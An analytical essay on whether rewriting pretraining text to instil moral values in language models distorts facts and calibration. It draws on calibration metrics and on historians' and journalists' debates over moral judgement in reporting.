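# Factual distortion when pretraining text is rewritten to carry values

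## What it means to rewrite pretraining text so that it carries values

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, such as news reports, encyclopedia articles, textbooks and forum posts. Some researchers now alter that text before training so that the model picks up moral values along with the facts. In one version, called value-carrying rewriting, a second language model (the generator) replaces each page with a new one that keeps the subject and adds moral guidance. The aim is better behaviour, but the model then learns from a machine-written page instead of the original. If the new page contains an error, the model can learn the correct fact only from other pages on the same subject.

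### Pretraining, post-training and the case for early values

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer splits a very large body of text, the corpus, into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, write the quantity that training pushes down as

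$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_N \mid x_0,\dots,x_{N-1})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_N$ for the token that actually came next, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the corpus. A model that gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5 pays a loss of about 0.69; at 0.05 it pays about 3. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If nine drug leaflets in ten have "may cause dizziness" and the tenth has "causes dizziness", the model does best by reproducing the nine-to-one split, whatever the drug does.

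The result is a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a better assistant, usually through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) followed by training on preferences or rewards. Developers have mostly instilled values at this stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through post-training and found that fine-tuning on example conversations generally sets a model's values, and that later preference training rarely changes them.

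The worry is that further training can undo post-training. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models further and found that they drifted back towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. Their explanation is that the pretraining dataset is far larger than the alignment dataset, and when a little new data disturbs the model, it loses its fit to the smaller dataset much faster than to the larger one. Even harmless data can have this effect. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ordinary safety-trained models on school mathematics, and the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complies with) nearly quadrupled. It rose only marginally for SafeLM, their model with altered pretraining text.

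Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, take this idea close to its limit. They want to instill values "from training token 1 onward" and expect existing language models to do the rewriting. In their example, a kind grandfather who teaches forestry along with lessons about stewardship replaces a dry encyclopedia entry. They discuss how to specify the values, whether customers would prefer a neutral base model, and how to process so much text. They don't discuss whether the rewritten text would be factually accurate, although the new model would get all its training text from the old one.

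The evidence on how early to introduce the values is less settled than that proposal suggests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began the same interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run. The later starts often produced a more robust model under ordinary text generation, but starting at 0% worked best when the researchers used safety tags to steer the output. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) got most of their benefit from documents they added only in the last tenth of base-model training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic added their documents after pretraining, and the gains lasted through reinforcement learning.

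Some evidence points the other way. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that moral commentary throughout pretraining changed a model's value priorities, while the same commentary at the end did not. Values learned in midtraining, the closing phase before post-training, can also weaken during later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model's score for compassion towards animals fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after training on general helpfulness data, though training on code made no significant difference.

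This dispute matters for factual accuracy because timing determines how much existing text a developer has reason to rewrite. If adding new documents near the end of training is enough, developers don't need to rewrite the history pages.

### Five ways to change a corpus

Take a passage about a town and an event that never existed:

> In March 1847 the governor of Varnholt ordered soldiers to clear the grain market. Nineteen people died, according to the parish register. In a dispatch the governor wrote that the crowd may have fired first.

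A developer who wants the corpus to carry values can do five things with it.

| Intervention | What the model then trains on |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the document | Nothing about Varnholt |
| Tag it | "[violence]", then the three sentences unchanged |
| Rewrite it | "In March 1847 a cruel governor sent soldiers against the hungry people in Varnholt's grain market. Nineteen innocent people died. No ruler should ever answer a plea for bread with guns." |
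| Add moral commentary | The three sentences unchanged, then: "Even if someone in the crowd did fire first, I think it was wrong to send soldiers into a full market." |
| Add new documents | The three sentences unchanged and, elsewhere in the corpus, a new story about an officer who refuses to fire on a crowd |

Removal is the most common of these methods, according to Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Safe Data*. It cannot make any statement false, but it leaves the model knowing less. Li and colleagues built a toy medical world of compounds and their effects and trained small models on statements about it. When they deleted every statement that mentioned a harmful effect, accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

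*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes an early form of tagging, in which a "good" or "bad" marker precedes each sentence or line. Li and colleagues' own method falls between labeling a document and commenting on it. They insert a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every hundred words or so, and name the type of harm in unsafe text, but they don't give reasons for the verdict.

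Rewriting is the only one of the five that replaces the source's words, so the facts survive only as far as the generator carries them over. Sam and colleagues describe a version that is meant to keep the useful factual content while explaining why the behaviour in question is unsafe. Commentary and new documents leave the source unchanged but can introduce their own errors. For example, a comment that began "After the soldiers fired without warning" would put a claim beside a text that does not support it.

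### Fidelity, and how true sentences can mislead

Fidelity is how far a rewritten text makes the same factual claims as its source, with the same strength. A rewrite can lose fidelity in four ways. Omission drops a claim, as the rewrite in the table drops the governor's dispatch. Alteration changes a claim, such as by turning nineteen dead into ninety. Invention adds a claim, such as the plea for bread, since the original doesn't say why anyone was in the market. The fourth way is to change a claim's strength, usually by removing or adding a hedge, a word or phrase that limits what a sentence asserts. Removing one turns "the crowd may have fired first" into "the crowd fired first", while adding one can produce "some believe that people died", which is weaker than a parish register warrants.

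The word "cruel" is harder to classify. Philosophers call it a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and a checker has to decide whether the source supports the description. Here it does not, because the passage contains nothing about the governor's motives or manner.

Research on hallucination, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, usually distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). This distinction covers alteration and some invention, but not omission, because a text that leaves out a fact doesn't contradict it. Maini and colleagues report that their early rewriting prompts produced text that skipped critical details.

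Omission also explains how a text can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. If a rewrite keeps the first two sentences about Varnholt but drops the third, a reader will conclude that the soldiers attacked an unarmed crowd. If it keeps the first and third but drops the second, the reader will picture a riot in which nobody died. A checker who marks each sentence true or false would find no errors in either version, because every remaining sentence matches the source.

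Omissions can distort the frequencies a model learns from a corpus even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a hundred accounts of market riots record who fired first: the crowd in 40 and the soldiers in 60. A generator instructed to teach a lesson about state violence omits this detail from 30 of the 40 accounts in which the crowd fired first and keeps it in all the others. That leaves 10 cases against 60, so a model that learns frequencies from the corpus will put the crowd's share at one in seven instead of two in five. If the generator had instead dropped the detail through carelessness from three quarters of the accounts in each group, 10 and 15 would remain and the crowd's share would be unchanged. One-sided omissions are therefore worse than a simple count of omissions would suggest, and moral guidance is the kind of instruction that could cause them.

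### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out right. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort a model's answers into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

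$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of groups, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of those answers that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence. A perfect score is 0.

Say a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets three right, an accuracy of 60% and a gap of 0.3. It gives the other five at 60% confidence and gets four right, an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so

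$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\times 0.3 + \tfrac{5}{10}\times 0.2 = 0.25.$$

Overall, the model was 75% confident and 70% correct, which looks fine. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap so that overconfidence in one place cannot cancel underconfidence in another.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) points out that the measure depends on the choice of groups and that a low error does not imply knowledge. For example, if seven pictures in ten show cats, a model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence scores a perfect 0.

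Language models seldom give a numerical confidence with their answers, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimate it by asking a model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one), and taking the share of the largest group. On this measure, base models are well calibrated on question-answering tasks. They suggest this is because pretraining should find easy ways to lower the loss, and a model that is 70% confident where it is right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers.

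### Three suspected harms

That argument also shows where rewriting could do damage. Pretraining fits the model to the corpus, so if a generator has changed "may have fired first" to "fired first" throughout, the model can match its corpus perfectly and still be overconfident about what happened in 1847. The suspected harm is **worse calibration**, meaning that a model pretrained on value-carrying rewrites has a higher calibration error on factual questions than one pretrained on the originals. Higher error, especially on questions where the original text hedged, would be evidence for this harm, and equal errors on a question set large enough to reveal a gap would be evidence against it. A fall in accuracy would not settle the question, because a model that has lost facts can stay calibrated if its confidence falls to match.

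Rewriting might also produce **anachronistic judgement**, which means judging people in the past by standards or concepts that were not available to them. If it does, a model trained on rewrites should bring in such standards more often than a model trained on originals when someone asks for a description of a period, not a verdict. For example, it might describe a medieval physician's bloodletting as a failure to obtain informed consent. The claim would lose support if the model could explain what the physician's contemporaries considered good practice and keep any verdict of its own separate. Condemnation alone is not evidence of anachronism. If a Varnholt newspaper of 1847 had called the shooting murder, a model that repeated the charge and named the newspaper would be reporting the period correctly.

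A model may also **confuse what is with what ought to be**. If so, its factual errors should favor the morally preferable answer more often than a comparable model's errors do. For example, it might say the governor was punished, because he deserved to be, or underestimate how common a condemned practice was. Evidence against the claim would include errors that fall evenly in both directions, or a model that can answer "Was it legal?" and "Was it right?" differently wherever the record calls for different answers.

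A model could show any one of these without the others. For example, it might moralise about the bloodletting while getting every date right and stating each claim with appropriate confidence.

Testing any of them requires care in choosing what to compare. Post-training has a large effect of its own. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found 10 to 35 times as many high-confidence errors in instruction-tuned models as in base models, across five model families. The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, which leaves the format's contribution unknown. A fair test therefore compares base models with base models, or gives both models identical post-training and prompts.

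It also has to separate the effects of the moral aim from those of rewriting itself, because any generator drops details and changes style. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) has a suitable design, but it uses newly written text rather than rewritten history. One pipeline, with Claude Opus 5 as the generator, produced two corpora. The first drew on the constitution, or written list of values, that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The second drew on a fictional handbook of careful work that had a similar structure and tone but no ethical content. Nobody appears to have applied such a control to rewritten history, journalism or science and then measured all three harms.

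## What historians and journalists have argued about judging while reporting

Historians have argued for well over a century about whether a writer can condemn people in the past and still describe them accurately. In America, the dispute goes back at least to the preacher Theodore Parker, who attacked the historian W. H. Prescott for declining to condemn the conquistadors (American Heritage, *Should The Historian Make Moral Judgments?*). A generator that adds moral guidance to a history page faces the same problem, so these arguments may suggest ways it could go wrong. They can't show how often it would, because the historians argued from examples and did not count errors.

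### Acton and Creighton on the popes

In 1887 the Anglican clergyman Mandell Creighton was editing the *English Historical Review* and writing a long history of the papacy. Lord Acton, a liberal Catholic historian, reviewed two volumes of the history for Creighton's journal and objected to much in them. The two men then argued in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* of April 1887 over how to treat the popes who ran the Inquisition.

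Acton's first objection was to Creighton's factual claim that the later medieval papacy was tolerant and enlightened. Acton replied that the popes from Innocent III onward had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. He could have understood a historian who thought the heretics deserved it, but Creighton had written about the papacy "not as exercising a just severity, but as not exercising any severity". Acton suspected that a mild view of persecution had made it easier to speak pleasantly of almost everyone involved. If he was right, Creighton's leniency kept a fact from his readers, and writers can distort the record by avoiding harsh verdicts as well as by making them.

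Creighton had also asked for special consideration for people in high office. Acton refused to make allowances for either date or rank. He held that ethics had changed little "between St. John and the Victorian era", so a pope around 1500 could find the relevant standard in his own scripture. Acton was therefore denying the charge of anachronism. He also wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", so any presumption should be against the powerful, whom no court is likely to try. He thought history would lose its authority if historians relaxed the moral code for a genius or a king, because they would soon relax it for their own party too.

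Acton's test case was Charles Borromeo, a papal minister whom the Church later made a saint. An Italian government had offered a reward for the heads of some fugitive subjects, presumably Protestants, and nobody had claimed it. Borromeo wrote a letter saying that the pope was getting impatient. Acton asked what an honest historian should call the man who wrote it.

Acton was a severe judge, but he separated moral judgment from questions of fact. He wrote that whether Pope Sixtus IV was infamous for authorising the Spanish Inquisition depended on one's view of persecution, but that whether he was responsible for it "depends simply on the ordinary evidence of history". A reader who rejects Acton's verdict on Sixtus can still use his account of what Sixtus signed.

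The code itself is less consistent. *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*, which reprints extracts from his letters, includes an editors' note on the "uncompromising rigidity" of his standards. One of his rules is that time and place are no excuse for anyone in Christendom. Another is that historians should judge actions by whether they promote conscience. Yet he also wrote that the "notion and analysis of Conscience" was scarcely older than 1700. He could answer that people had consciences long before anyone analysed them, but Sixtus, who died in 1484, would hardly have recognised the test in the form Acton gave it.

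Creighton answered that he agreed with Acton's principles but wanted to allow more for circumstances. He pointed out that the English once hanged people for stealing sheep because they thought the crime deserved it. He argued that someone who sincerely believed heresy threatened society had likewise made an intellectual mistake, and had not necessarily committed a moral crime. Creighton wanted to recognize degrees of guilt, but added that pity for past statesmen was "no reason for not saying what they did". He conceded the point about Sixtus, writing, "I think he knew better." What Sixtus knew is a question of fact, and Creighton reconsidered it only because Acton had pressed him about blame.

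### Butterfield's case against judging

Butterfield (1931) criticized Acton by name in *The Whig Interpretation of History*. "Whig" was his label for historians who describe the past as progress towards the liberties of their own day. He argued that historians can explain how upbringing, pressures and beliefs led someone to act, but that no amount of explanation settles how guilty the person was. Acton had seen this difficulty and advised historians to lean towards severity in doubtful cases. Butterfield thought this advice made the whole practice of moral judgment absurd, because it meant treating the dead unjustly to keep moral standards strict among the living.

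Butterfield also thought that judging makes historians worse at their job. Mary Tudor persecuted Protestants, while Catherine de' Medici sought toleration in France. A moralist praises Catherine, condemns Mary and stops there. Butterfield wanted the historian to keep asking why each acted as she did until both courses seemed natural, and he noted that Mary may have been the more sincere believer. Acton had quoted with approval a warning that too much explaining ends in too much excusing, and Butterfield read this as permission to stop explaining early. Butterfield's view amounts to an empirical claim that texts with more condemnation contain less explanation. He supports it with a close reading of Acton and some remarks on whig historians in general, which make it plausible but don't establish it.

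His ban covers only assigning moral responsibility. He lets historians write that Napoleon lied, that Mary persecuted, or that someone was a coward or a fanatic, though most readers will hear blame in those words. He also compares historians to expert witnesses who keep "offering opinions concealed within their evidence", much as a careless rewrite does through its choice of adjectives.

Butterfield returned to the subject in a 1951 essay, "Moral Judgments in History". An essay in Partisan Review (1957) summarised his arguments against judging. The first is that all people are sinners, so the moral differences between them are trivial. The second is that even if those differences matter, we see other people only from outside and can't grade them. The third is that even if we could grade people, the wish to do so is a wish for illegitimate power, which corrupts the judge and gets in the way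 of understanding. The first argument will not persuade readers who don't share its theology. The second is stronger, and it counts against praise as much as blame, though moralising texts about national heroes are rarely criticised on that ground.

### Berlin, Carr and Bloxham

The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended judgement in a lecture called "History as an Alibi", which Oxford University Press published in 1954 as *Historical Inevitability*. He reasoned that we blame people only if they could have acted otherwise, so blame would make no sense if class, nation or the spirit of the age fixed everything they did. But he argued that nobody, including historians, thinks or talks as though that were true, and that doing so would mean giving up most of the words we use to describe people. In his view, a historian who tries to remove all evaluation confuses the study of people with natural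 science.

In *A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin's Philosophy of History*, Maar identifies the main assumption behind Berlin's argument, which is that a causal view of history leads to a determinism so extreme that it rules out free will. Many philosophers deny this and think a person can be responsible for an act that had causes. Berlin's point about vocabulary still holds, though, because it depends only on the observation that words like "betrayed" and "murdered" describe some acts better than blander words do.

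E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, reviewed Berlin anonymously in the *Times Literary Supplement* and later gave a fuller answer in *What Is History?* (1961). In the opening chapter, "The Historian and His Facts", Carr argues that historians choose which facts count: millions of people have crossed the Rubicon, but we hear only about Caesar. In a later chapter he argues that historians should judge institutions rather than individuals, so they may condemn a slave-owning society without having to condemn the individual slave-owner. He worries that denouncing individuals lets everyone else off, and gives the example of Germans after the war who welcomed attacks on Hitler's personal wickedness because these spared them a judgement on the society that produced him.

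I doubt that the line holds, and so did

 the abolitionists, who built much of their case against slavery out of what named slave-owners had done. An institution consists largely of people's acts, and it is hard to condemn one while holding no opinion about anybody who ran it. Carr also preferred "progressive" and "reactionary" to "good" and "bad". Those words invite a historian to judge an act by what later succeeded, and what later succeeded is a poor guide to what mattered at the time.

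Most historians have stayed nearer to Butterfield in principle. Wright, in *History as a Moral Science*, a presidential address to the American Historical Association (AHA), granted that bringing morality back into history ran against historians' basic training. Donald Bloxham's *History and Morality* (2020) argues that historians judge anyway, and that their works are full of tacit verdicts and would look strange without them. He wants historians to think harder about how they justify their judgements instead of trying to remove them. He also says they owe it to the people who acted to take them on their own terms, and to the people affected to show what was done to them.

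This seems most obviously right for slavery. *Morality and slavery* (2006) argues that historians of slavery cannot escape moral judgement, and that the moral weight of the subject has made their interpretations swing between extremes, such as stressing the coercive power of the system or the agency of the enslaved. It mentions the controversy over where Olaudah Equiano was born. He published a famous account of an African childhood and the slave ship, but a baptismal record and a ship's muster roll give his birthplace as Carolina. People on both sides can have moral reasons to hope for one answer, but those reasons are not evidence for whether the records outweigh his own word.

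### Three things called anachronism

Critics of moral history often call it anachronistic, but they use the word to mean at least three different things. The case of Michael Servetus can illustrate all of them. Geneva burned Servetus, a theologian who denied the Trinity, in October 1553, after John Calvin had helped to prosecute him.

The sentence "It was wrong to burn Servetus" applies a standard that most people hold today and makes no claim about what Calvin thought or what Genevans believed. Someone who disagrees with it disagrees about ethics. It may be tactless or beside the point in an encyclopedia, but it contains no factual error and leaves nothing out. The judgement isn't even anachronistic, because Sebastian Castellio published a book against killing heretics within months of the execution.

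The sentence "Calvin had Servetus burned because he opposed freedom of expression" credits Calvin with a position on a modern concept and makes that position his motive. The historian Quentin Skinner attacked this habit in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He held that we cannot say someone meant or did something if they could never have come to accept that description as correct. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer whom later scholars credited with a view on the separation of powers, a doctrine that took shape some two centuries after his death. Skinner's rule fits intentions better than effects, because a physician in 1348 could spread bacteria without having the concept of bacteria but could not have decided to spread them. A text that gets a motive wrong in this way is false about the past, whether or not anyone draws a moral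 from it.

The third practice is to choose events by how things turned out. A writer might trace a line from Castellio through John Locke to modern guarantees of religious liberty, using only true sentences, and leave out that Philip Melanchthon, one of the most respected Protestant theologians of the time, wrote to Calvin to approve of the execution. Butterfield complained that whig historians draw such lines, for instance from Luther to modern liberty, and forget that they invented them. All histories select events, but the selection distorts when readers take it for a fair sample and conclude that toleration was a common opinion in 1553. The one-sided omissions in the market-riot example mislead in the same way.

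A moral judgement can imply a factual claim. "Calvin should have known better" implies that he could have, which depends on what he had read and heard. Acton and Creighton argued about this when they discussed Sixtus. A rewrite can therefore add "this was wrong" without changing the facts, but it needs a source to add "he knew it was wrong".

### The dispute over presentism

American historians have debated much of this as the problem of presentism. In her 2002 column in Perspectives on History, Lynn Hunt, then president of the American Historical Association, criticized two trends, interpreting the past in present-day terms and losing interest in anything before the twentieth century. She thought that presentism at its worst encourages "a kind of moral complacency and self-congratulation". Her students quickly spotted the racism in Hegel's remarks on Africa. They then saw that their condescension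 to Hegel rested on the same belief as his condescension to others, that later people see further. Hunt did not want historians to drop such findings or become relativists. She thought the problem had "no ready solution" and recommended keeping a tension between present concerns and respect for the past.

Twenty years later another AHA president, James Sweet, made a similar complaint in a column for Perspectives on History (2022). He wrote that a new, politically driven history "often ignores the values and mores of people in their own times". Within two days he apologised for the harm the column had caused, but stood by his concern about method.

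Sweet's examples are more informative than his label for them. At Elmina Castle, a former slave-trading depot in Ghana, he heard a guide say that "Ghanaians" had unknowingly sent their "servants" into chattel slavery. The guide did not mention warfare or African slavery, and the tour catered to African Americans although, by Sweet's figure, less than one per cent of the captives who passed through Elmina reached North America. The guide applied a modern nationality to the past, made a doubtful claim about what the sellers knew, and left out the wars. These are errors of fact and selection rather than judgements of the past by modern standards, and a historian could correct them without taking a view on whether moral judgement belongs in history.

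Priya Satia, a historian at Stanford, replied in Perspectives on History (2022) that Sweet had not named any historian who committed the fault, and that his main exhibit, the *New York Times*'s 1619 Project, was journalism. This seems a fair criticism of a column about the state of a discipline. She also argued that scholars had not imposed a modern concern with race on the nineteenth century, since Indian rebels in 1857 wrote about the daily humiliations of British racism. In her view, the past looks most foreign when historians listen only to the powerful. A checker who asks whether a standard "was available at the time" therefore has to ask to whom it was available, and a generator trained mostly on the writing of officials and landowners may get the answer wrong.

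Others defended presentism up to a point. In an essay republished by Bunk, David Bell, a historian of France, argued that questions from the present can reveal things that people at the time did not see. Clio and the Contemporary's *What AHA President James Sweet Got Wrong—And Right* (2022) maintains that Sweet misread Hunt, who had described presentism as a permanent feature of historical writing rather than something to keep out of it. From the other side, *Who Decides How History Should Be Studied?* argues that presentists are mostly making a value judgement about what should matter in history, and that they need to defend it. That seems right, and it explains why the dispute was so hard to settle with evidence.

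The Stanford Humanities Center found the tone of the AHA's annual meeting in January 2023 to be business as usual, but the disagreement had not gone away. In The Perfect Response's account of a conference discussion, Sweet said that the historian's job is to give as full a context as the sources allow, and many doubted that description can be separated from judgement. Later in 2023 David Armitage published a defence of present-minded history. Boston 1775's *More than ever, historians must write to the present* (2023) quotes its joke that whatever presentism is, historians agree "that they're against it".

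### Washington and the cherry tree

George Washington died in December 1799. Within weeks, Mason Locke Weems, a clergyman turned travelling bookseller, wrote to his publisher that millions of people longed to read about Washington. Weems planned to show that Washington owed his rise to his virtues. His biography came out in 1800 and sold very well, and in 1806 he added the cherry tree story, which Americans still know.

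In Weems's version, George is about six and tries his new hatchet on his father's young English cherry tree, damaging the bark so badly that the tree probably never recovers. When his father asks who did it, the boy hesitates, says that he can't tell a lie, and confesses. His father embraces him and declares the confession worth more than a thousand trees. The passage also carries a lesson for parents, because shortly before this Weems has the father explain that some parents teach their children to lie by beating them for every small fault.

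Weems says he heard the story of the hatchet and the cherry tree from an elderly lady, a distant relative who had spent time with the family as a girl. He doesn't name her. No letter, diary or earlier biography supports the story, and he printed it nearly seventy years after the supposed event. Historians generally treat it as an invention, since they have no reason to believe it, though they can't prove it false.

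The later retellings matter more for rewriting. They usually left out the elderly lady, so a report of what somebody said became a plain statement about Washington. Many also had him chop the tree down. Each teller could keep the moral while departing further from Weems's version, and had no particular reason to check it, since the lesson worked either way.

The story describes an unsupported event that a writer included because of what it teaches. It would have passed a test for anachronism, since people valued honesty in the 1730s and a boy of six could have understood it. It also condemns nobody, so Butterfield's warnings about indignation don't obviously apply. But it suggests something false about the adult Washington, which makes it a small case of confusing what is with what ought to be. Washington ran spies during the Revolutionary War, and in 1781 he tried hard to make the British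 expect an attack on New York while he marched on Yorktown. This will surprise a reader who has learned that he could not lie.

### Objectivity and "moral clarity" in journalism

Journalists have had a dispute similar to the one among historians. In *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists* (2020), an essay in the *New York Times*, Wesley Lowery argued that American newsrooms had let mostly white editors decide what counts as neutral. He wanted reporters to aim for fairness and truth, with "moral clarity", instead of the appearance of objectivity. He objected to the phrase "officer-involved shooting", for example, and wanted reporters to write that the police shot someone.

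The replacement sounds harsher and is also more informative, because it identifies who fired. Here Lowery's complaint resembles Acton's about the missing Inquisition, since both men objected to leaving out a fact to avoid giving offence.

Martin Baron, Lowery's former editor at the *Washington Post*, defended objectivity in *We Want Objective Judges and Doctors. Why Not Journalists Too?* (2023). He said it meant approaching a story with an open mind, checking the evidence thoroughly and reporting the findings plainly, and that it had never meant neutrality or equal space for both sides. Baron and Lowery would presumably both print "the police shot someone" once a reporter had established it, but they differ more over what should guide the reporter before then.

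After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, some witnesses said that Brown had been surrendering, and protesters adopted the chant "hands up, don't shoot". In March 2015 the US Justice Department published one report that found those witness accounts unreliable and another that found that the Ferguson police routinely violated the rights of Black residents. A reporter who condemned the department would have been right, but would still have had no good grounds for reporting that Brown had his hands up.

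### What each position would tell a rewriter

Suppose someone has to rewrite the three sentences about the Varnholt grain market, including the governor's claim that the crowd may have fired first.

Acton would have them keep all of this and then condemn the governor, making no allowance for his era or office. But if a generator followed his advice about doubtful cases and resolved every "may have" against the person in power, it would be right about some governors, and its errors would all be against the others. A model trained on the results would be too confident that officials are guilty. A rewriter can follow Acton safely only by also adopting his distinction between responsibility and infamy and keeping each "may have" as it is.

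Creighton would ask what the governor believed and what other officials of the time would have done, and would adjust the blame accordingly. Butterfield would ask similar questions but withhold the verdict. Both need information that the three sentences don't contain. A historian can look for it in an archive, but a generator with only the page must either leave the gap or make something up, so in practice following their advice means adding very little.

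Berlin would accept strong ordinary words where the evidence supports them. "Killed" might be better than "died", but the passage doesn't identify who killed the nineteen, and Skinner's rule would also stop the rewriter from stating that the governor meant to suppress the right of assembly. Carr would criticise a government that responds to trouble in a food market with troops, rather than the governor. Bloxham would want the rewriter to state the judgement openly, give reasons for it, and pay some attention to the people who died.

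Lowery would look for the sentence that hides who acted, and Baron would ask how anyone knows who fired first. Since nobody knows, they would arrive at much the same text for this passage. The rewriter would keep the claim, attribute it to the governor, and put any moral lesson in a separate sentence, so that a reader could reject the lesson without losing a fact.

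## What a language model should learn, in theory, from facts mixed with verdicts

A rewriter who puts the moral lesson in a separate sentence assumes that the lesson can be separated from the facts, which philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century. Even if it can be, a language model might blend two sentences that a human reader would keep separate, and the mathematics of training gives a fairly definite account of when it should. These arguments are useful for deciding where to look for factual damage, but not for measuring it, because they describe an ideal learner and use invented numbers.

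### "Is", "ought" and thick terms

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Later philosophers turned this complaint into a rule of logic, under which "Soldiers killed nineteen people" does not entail that the soldiers acted wrongly unless we add a moral premise about killing.

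The rule also holds in reverse, so "The governor deserved punishment" does not entail that anybody punished him. This direction matters more for rewriting, because a generator with moral instructions starts from the values and may supply facts to suit them. In *Values within reason*, the social theorist Sayer (2017) notes that social scientists quote the slogan "no ought from is" but mostly fear that their values will distort their account of the facts.

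Thick terms such as "cruel" make the rule harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) contrasts them with thin terms such as "good" and "wrong", which convey an evaluation of an action but little else about it. Bernard Williams, who popularized the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), pointed out that the facts constrain how we use thick terms. For example, it would be a mistake to call a soldier a coward if he had held a bridge alone for an hour.

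Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, used thick terms in a general argument against dividing statements into facts and values. For example, a historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion is using "cruelty" in a causal explanation. Philippa Foot had earlier used the word "rude" to argue, against Hume, that a value judgement can follow from facts. Roughly, behaviour is rude if it offends people by showing a lack of respect, so anyone who accepts that it did so must accept that it was rude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) discusses her argument alongside one from John McDowell, who doubted that we can separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term. He thought that an outsider who didn't understand why people care about cruelty could not predict which new cases they would call cruel.

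Defenders of Hume reply that accepting a thick description still leaves the moral question open. Interrupting a speaker is rude, for example, but it isn't wrong if the building is on fire. Ernest Nagel wanted to separate judgements that characterise from judgements that appraise. A doctor who calls a patient anaemic after a blood count is characterising the patient, and a doctor who calls anaemia undesirable is appraising the condition. This works well for anaemia because there is a number to check. McDowell's argument is most persuasive in cases like cruelty, where there is no such measurement.

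Someone checking rewritten pages doesn't need to settle any of this if they can tell whether the source supports the word. But McDowell's argument suggests that checkers will disagree about borderline cases, and that a longer rulebook won't remove all of the disagreement.

### Died, killed, massacred

The best-known defence of evaluative wording in factual writing compares four statements about Germany under Nazi rule: the country was depopulated, millions of people died, millions were killed, and millions were massacred. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar presented them in the 1970s as a famous example of Isaiah Berlin's, but gave no reference. They fit Berlin's defence of ordinary moral vocabulary in *Historical Inevitability*, but his authorship is probable rather than established. Sayer gives a two-sentence version about the concentration camps, in which thousands either "died" or "were systematically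 exterminated", and cites a 1967 essay by Charles Taylor instead of Berlin.

Bhaskar held that all four sentences are true and that the most evaluative one is also the most precise. "Died" suggests natural causes, and "killed" leaves out that the deaths were part of an organised campaign. Sayer makes the same point about "exterminated". He adds that neutral substitutes can mislead, as when an army calls the civilians it has killed "collateral damage".

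They are right that the evaluative word can be more accurate. But the examples also show that a sentence can use the right word and still get other facts wrong. The sentence with "massacred" has the right verb but puts the crime in the wrong place, since the Nazis killed most of their victims outside Germany, largely in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union. Sayer's "exterminated" is better than "died", but "thousands" badly understates the number in the camps, which was in the millions.

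A fuller description can also do without the strong word. "The German state planned and carried out the killing of about six million Jews, by shooting, gas and starvation" contains no thick term and is more informative than any of Bhaskar's four sentences. "Massacred" is usefully brief, but it is more accurate than "died" because it conveys information about who acted and how.

A stronger word asserts more, so it can be false in more ways. A generator that changes "died" to "were massacred" in the Varnholt passage adds claims about the killers and the victims, with no evidence for either. But the same edit would improve a page that already described soldiers shooting prisoners.

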